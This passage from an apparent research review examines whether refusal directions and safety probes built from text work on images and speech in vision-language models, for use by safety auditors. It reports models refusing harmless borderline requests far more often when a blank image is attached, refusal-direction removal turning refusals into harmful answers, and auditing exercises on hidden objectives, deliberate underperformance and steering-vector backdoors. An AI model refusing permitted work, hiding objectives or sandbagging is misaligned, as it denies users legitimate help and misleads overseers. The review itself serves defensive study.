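| 20 | 65.6% | 20.2% | 54.9% | 17.5% |

About two thirds of the ordinary autoencoder's shared latents respond to different things in images and in text. In the structured version, the latents that remain shared match more often across images and text, but except at layer 5, one name could describe a smaller proportion of all its latents. One of its latents fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another fires on descriptions of Pomeranian dogs and on pictures of city skylines. An auditor who named that latent from text and used it to search images for dogs would find pictures of skylines instead.

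Suppressing a single latent may not remove a concept, even if the latent is well named. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first, so that latents for trucks and jeeps, for example, fall into a group for vehicles. The researchers tried to suppress ten such concepts in Qwen3-VL 4B, in 1,000 tests on photographs. Suppressing the best single latent removed the concept from the model's description in 34.1% of cases, and suppressing its whole group did so in 40.1%, compared with 12.4% for random concepts. This dictionary was in the image encoder, before the projector, so the result may not hold for visual tokens inside the language model. But it suggests that one latent should not be treated as the whole of a concept, since the object remained in the description about 60% of the time even when the whole group was suppressed.

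## Safety probes and refusal directions carried from text to images

A safety auditor often doesn't need a full dictionary of features. One number may be enough, such as how strongly the activations indicate a harmful request, or how close the model is to refusing. Researchers have built such probes and directions for language models from text alone. Harmful photographs are especially hard to collect, so a direction that worked on both text and images would save a lot of effort. Tests from 2026 found that refusal directions built from text also have an effect when the input is an image or speech. However, the cutoff that separates harmful from harmless text is much less likely to work on images.

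### Building a refusal direction from text

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a language model refuses a request. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a direction computed without any images also works on pictures. They computed it in four steps:

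1. Give the model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary instructions as text.
2. Keep the harmful instructions that the model refuses and the ordinary ones that it answers.
3. At each layer, record the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
4. Subtract the mean activation for answered instructions from the mean for refused ones, and scale the result to length 1.

The refusal score of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is its projection on this direction, $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. To see whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers strengthened whatever amount of it was already present:

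$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the score, which pushes the model towards refusing if the score is positive and towards answering if it is negative.

The researchers asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". At most layers, steering with the refusal direction from text made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction separates the two to some extent. But steering also made the models refuse many safe pictures. Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10.

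### Why safe pictures score like refused requests

D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma 3's activations and found that safe and unsafe images both projected strongly towards refusal. They attribute this to a component that all images share, which points partly along the refusal direction.

In a toy example with invented numbers, safe text scores −1 and unsafe text scores +1, so a cutoff at zero separates them. Images add 3 to every score.

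| Content | Score as text | Score as an image | Image score minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Unsafe | +1 | 4 | +1 |

Both images are above the cutoff, and steering with $\alpha = 1$ raises their scores to 4 and 8, so the model moves towards refusing both. Subtracting the constant restores the original scores.

To estimate the constant without collecting any harmful images, D'Incà and colleagues ran randomly coloured images through the model and subtracted their mean activation from that of every picture. They measured the effect with a separation score:

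$$\mathrm{Sep} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unsafe}}\cos(\mathbf{h},\hat{\mathbf{d}}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}}\cos(\mathbf{h},\hat{\mathbf{d}})$$

Before the subtraction, the score was close to zero for Gemma 3 and only slightly higher for the other two models. Afterwards it rose in all three.

Centring can raise the separation score without making the direction better at ranking images. In the toy example, the safe and unsafe images are 2 apart along the refusal direction both before and after centring. The cosine changes because it also depends on the length of the activation. Suppose all images also share a component of size 10 at right angles to the refusal direction. Before centring, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.37, a separation of about 0.18. Centring removes both shared components, so the cosines become −1 and 1, and the separation rises to 2. Centring therefore doesn't help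 an auditor who only ranks images by their scores, but it matters a great deal to one who uses a fixed cutoff.

The coloured images may also give a slightly wrong constant because they are harmless. If they scored 2 in the toy example, like other safe images, subtracting 2 would leave safe images at 0 and unsafe ones at 2, so the best cutoff would be 1.

D'Incà and colleagues based a steering method, MARS, on this correction. It steers only when the centred score is positive, and it uses text to choose the layer. The table shows how often five models refused to caption safe and unsafe pictures.

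| Model | No steering: safe / unsafe | MARS without centring: safe / unsafe | MARS: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

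Centring made the largest difference for Molmo2, which refused nearly everything without it. In both Qwen models, it reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe pictures, as raising a cutoff would. Centring with eight coloured images worked almost as well as with 128.

The same text directions also raised refusals of unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. MARS left scores on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images, almost unchanged in four models, but Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

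These experiments show that adding a text direction can cause refusals on images. They don't show that the model's own refusals of images depend on that direction, and they don't measure how many false alarms the score would produce if used as a monitor.

### A stricter test with speech

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran the missing test on speech. They used a synthetic voice to record 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on related subjects. They computed one refusal direction from the recordings and another from the same requests as text, then removed each direction while the model processed the recordings.

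They measured the effect on the first word of the answer. If $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of words that usually open a refusal and $\mathcal{C}$ a set that usually open a compliant answer, the refusal margin is

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}}e^{z_t}$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the average margin on harmful recordings was 6.85, a margin at which the refusal openings are about 940 times as probable as the compliant ones. Removing the speech direction at layer 16 lowered the average to −0.25, at which the two are nearly equally likely. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

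The text direction produced 99% of this change, although its cosine with the speech direction was only 0.76. Removing the text direction leaves about 65% of the speech direction's length in place, so most of what remained must have had little influence on refusal. The cosine between two directions can therefore be a poor guide to how well one can replace the other. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, with the speech direction producing 73% of the text direction's effect on text.

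Speech is an easier case than photographs because the recordings contain the exact words of the text requests, which the model may transcribe internally and then process as text. Foo and Lee partly checked this by rewording 47 requests so that they shared few words with the originals, and the effect was still 75% as large. But the model could still transcribe the reworded requests, so this test doesn't show whether the effect would hold for a photograph of a weapon, which has no words to transcribe.

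The study also shows that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to predict how much effect removing the direction will have. The probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, was at least 0.997 at every layer tested. But removing the direction at layer 8 changed the margin by only 0.10, while removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together changed it by 6.01. Later layers may therefore make up for the loss of a single direction, though most of the larger change could come from layer 15.

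Some of the direction may also reflect how the requests were worded, because only the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, its effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79.

A change in the first word does not always change the answer. Removing the refusal direction lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and zero in DeSTA.

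### How attaching any image shifts the activations

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured more directly the component that images share. They took harmful requests that a model refused as text and attached a harmless image to each. At three layers in each of five models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Pixtral families, they then subtracted the activation without the image from the activation with it.

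In all 15 cases, images shifted the activations for every request in roughly the same direction. Images from attack benchmarks shifted them almost the same way as harmless images did, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 between the two average shifts. Subtracting the average shift from harmless images made the models refuse more often. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the refusal rate for harmful requests with images rose from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed nothing.

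The size of this benefit depends on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases in most of their tests, and by that count the average gain was 41 percentage points. When another language model judged the replies instead, the gain was 8 points, because the judge also counted indirect refusals, which made the refusal rate before any intervention much higher.

The audit also trained probes to tell whether an attached image came from the harmless set or from an attack benchmark. Probes that used the whole activation averaged an AUC of 0.988. A score based only on the position along the shared shift had an AUC of 0.66, and one based only on the length of the rest of the activation had 0.59. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image differ mainly in how far they push the activation along the shared direction.

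I doubt this conclusion, because deleting the shared direction barely affected the probes that used the whole activation. Plenty of information about the images must therefore lie in other directions, and the length of the remainder is too crude a measure to detect it. The probes may also have learned to recognise the visual style of the attack images rather than anything harmful about them.

It is unclear whether images usually push activations towards refusal or away from it. Yin and colleagues found that a refusal direction computed from text had a positive cosine with the shift images cause in all 15 cases, averaging 0.35. They describe this direction as refused minus answered requests, which would mean images push towards refusal, in agreement with D'Incà and colleagues. But subtracting the direction made the models refuse more, so it probably points away from refusal, and images would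 then push that way too. The two studies also used mostly different models.

An auditor therefore has to measure the sign as well as the size of the shift. If images added −3 instead of 3 in the toy example, the safe image would score −4 and the unsafe image −2, so a cutoff at zero would flag neither.

The shift also has to be measured separately in each model. Yin and colleagues compared the shifts in LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. The cosines between the shifts were at most 0.04, and one model's shift did nothing useful in the other, although each test used only 20 prompts. The two models could still process images similarly. A rotation might align their axes, as it does for separately trained CLIP models, but the researchers compared the shifts without one.

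Refusal may also be easier to detect in some models than in others. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to decline any question whose answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. The models then declined many questions they had answered without this instruction. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a direction from the difference between declined and answered questions. This direction separated the two groups clearly in Qwen3-VL and moderately in LLaVA-1.6, but the groups largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. The questions were harmless, so refusals of harmful requests may follow a different pattern.

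### Blank images change refusals too

Attaching an image also affects models' answers. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmless requests to commercial models with and without a blank white image. Borderline requests are harmless questions that sound as if they might be harmful.

| Model | Neutral requests refused: text → with blank image | Borderline requests refused: text → with blank image |
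|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

A blank image can increase refusals even without a company's separate content filter. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL 8B themselves with no filter, and its refusal rate on borderline requests rose by about 30 points when a blank image was added. Three other open models showed no such increase. Adding the same number of text tokens did not raise Qwen3-VL's refusals above their usual level, so the longer input was not the cause. The blank image also had some benefit, reducing harmful answers to harmful requests by 5 to 18 points.

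The study's results fit the idea of a shared image component that moves models towards refusal, though the study did not examine activations. Such a shift would push borderline requests past the refusal cutoff but leave neutral ones well short of it.

The colour and size of the blank image also changed how often models refused. This matters for centring, which uses plain images as a neutral baseline. Averaging over many colours should help, but an auditor should also use the image size that users will send.

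### When the danger is only in the picture

A constant shift is fairly easy to correct. The problem is harder if the model responds less strongly to danger shown in an image than to danger described in text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that state the harmful purpose in words with requests whose harm depends on the picture. Qwen3-VL 8B responded safely to 98.3% of the first kind and 53.3% of the second.

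The researchers read 200 failures. In 37%, the response gave no sign that the model had detected the dangerous element. In the other 63%, the response addressed that element but did not treat it as dangerous. For example, one response identified a firearm and then gave advice about replacing its parts.

A refusal probe is likely to miss both kinds of failure, because it measures how close the model is to refusing, and its score stays low when the input doesn't trigger a refusal. A probe for the dangerous object might still detect the second kind, because the response shows that the model identified the object.

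Xiao and colleagues also found that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text tokens, while harmful parts of images received 3.0% of the attention to visual tokens. These figures are hard to compare because an image may have hundreds of visual tokens, while a short prompt has so few words that even one harmful word gets a sizeable share of the attention.

They then computed a direction from the difference between harmful text that the model refused and risky image-text requests that it answered. Adding this direction made the model more likely to refuse the risky requests. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, adding it affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. Because the direction was computed partly from images, it is weaker evidence of transfer than a direction computed from text alone.

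### Matched pairs and the model's own verdict

Safe and unsafe test images often differ in more than safety, so a probe can score well by detecting something else. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by pairing examples, each a picture with a question, and changing only one of the two. In 57 pairs, only one word of the question changes, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In 60 others, only the picture changes, as when "Can I cross the light now?" comes with two different traffic signals.

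Three models had to classify each combination as safe or unsafe. The researchers then copied activations from the safe version into the unsafe one, a method called activation patching. They measured how far the model's verdict moved:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer "safe". If $P$ is 0.1 for the unsafe version, 0.9 for the safe version and 0.7 after patching, then $R$ is $0.6/0.8$, or 0.75.

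In early layers, patching the changed word or the changed part of the picture moved the verdict. In later layers, only patching the last position of the prompt did. This shift happened at almost the same depth for both kinds of pair. The table gives the first layer where patching the last position moved the verdict more than halfway.

| Model | Number of layers | Changed word | Changed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
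| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

This suggests that a monitor at the last position could use the same layer for changed words and changed pictures. It doesn't show that the monitor could use the same direction, because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed a separate direction for each set of pairs. A simple next step would be to test the direction from changed words on changed pictures. The patching results cover only pairs that the models classified correctly, and only 15 to 25 of the 60 picture pairs met that condition.

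The researchers also used these directions to predict the model's verdicts from its activations, including wrong ones. On the picture pairs, the directions predicted the model's own verdict with an AUC of 0.94 or higher at the layers in the table. Measured against the correct labels, the AUC levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82 in later layers. Such a monitor shows what the model has concluded, so it will usually miss a danger that the model has misjudged.

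### Probes for harm, truthfulness and deception

A harm classifier that works on several modalities may still need training data from each of them. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) report 88.3% accuracy on images and 93.1% on audio in *OMNIGUARD*, but they trained the image classifier on image-text prompts and the audio classifier on synthetic speech. The harmful and harmless image prompts also came from different datasets, so the image classifier may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart.

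Verma and colleagues' method for choosing a layer could still help an auditor who wants to transfer a probe from text to images. At each layer, they measured how similar the representations of images and captions were, then subtracted the average for mismatched pairs from the average for matching pairs. The difference was largest at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo 7B, so that is a sensible place to try a text probe first. They did not test whether a text probe works on images there.

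Truthfulness probes can generalise poorly even within text. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to recognise correct answers on one task often fail on another, and that probes for different tasks have different directions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, marking true statements as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes with this weakness need careful testing before anyone applies them to images.

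I found no published test of a text-trained deception probe on image inputs. The closest is in *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which scores a text model's attention heads for truthfulness and uses the scores to adjust a vision-language model built on that text model. Adjusting Qwen3-VL 8B with scores from Qwen3 8B improved its results on two tests of whether models mention objects that aren't in a picture. Naming an absent object is an error rather than a lie, so this result provides little evidence about deception.

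An auditor may also want to reuse a probe from the text model that a vision-language model was built from. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well in fine-tuned versions of a model as in the original, even when the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But all the models were text-only, and the cutoffs for flagging a prompt did not transfer from one dataset to another. On one set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

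### Planted behaviours and laboratory practice

Most published auditing exercises with planted behaviours, such as AuditBench, use language models without images. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

I found no comparable exercise in which auditors look for a planted behaviour that only an image triggers, and compare tools built from text with tools built from images. That would be the most direct test of whether shared representations help an auditor. Researchers could plant the same behaviour twice, once with a written trigger and once with an image, and measure how often each set of tools finds it.

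*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors that add a steering vector inside the model. The detector measures how similar activations are between neighbouring layers and flags inputs whose pattern of similarity is unusual compared with clean examples. This can reveal that something has interfered with the computation, but it doesn't identify the concept that triggered the interference.

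The studies of internals on images and speech all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They don't show whether the large laboratories inspect their models' activations on image inputs before release. The natural place to look is the system cards that laboratories publish with their models.

### Checks before using a text-built probe on images

The auditor should recalibrate the probe first, because this takes little work. They should run it on harmless images of the kind users will send, with realistic prompts, and measure how far the scores shift from those for text. Plain coloured images can give a first estimate, but the final cutoff should come from labelled photographs. The auditor needs many of these to show that false alarms are rare. If none of 100 harmless images sets off the probe, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless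 images.

The auditor can then use paired inputs to test what the probe responds to, keeping a question such as "How do I use this?" the same and changing only what comes with it. The scores below are invented.

| Attached to the question | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Blank image | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Photo of a kettle | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Photo of a weapon | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Both probes give the weapon the highest score, but Probe A responds almost entirely to the presence of an image. Subtracting the blank image's score leaves the weapon with 0.2 on Probe A and 2.0 on Probe B. The auditor should also test a picture of the word "weapon", since a probe may score it the same as the object if the model can read text in images.

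The last check is a causal test, and Foo and Lee's speech experiment is a good template for it. On the same image inputs, the auditor removes the direction built from text, then one built from images, then a random one, and compares the effects. If removing the text direction has nearly the same effect as removing the image direction, that is good evidence that the text direction transfers. I found no published version of this comparison for refusal on photographs. Anyone who runs it should judge complete answers, because checking only first words or only stock phrases gave a misleading picture of how much the models' behaviour had changed.
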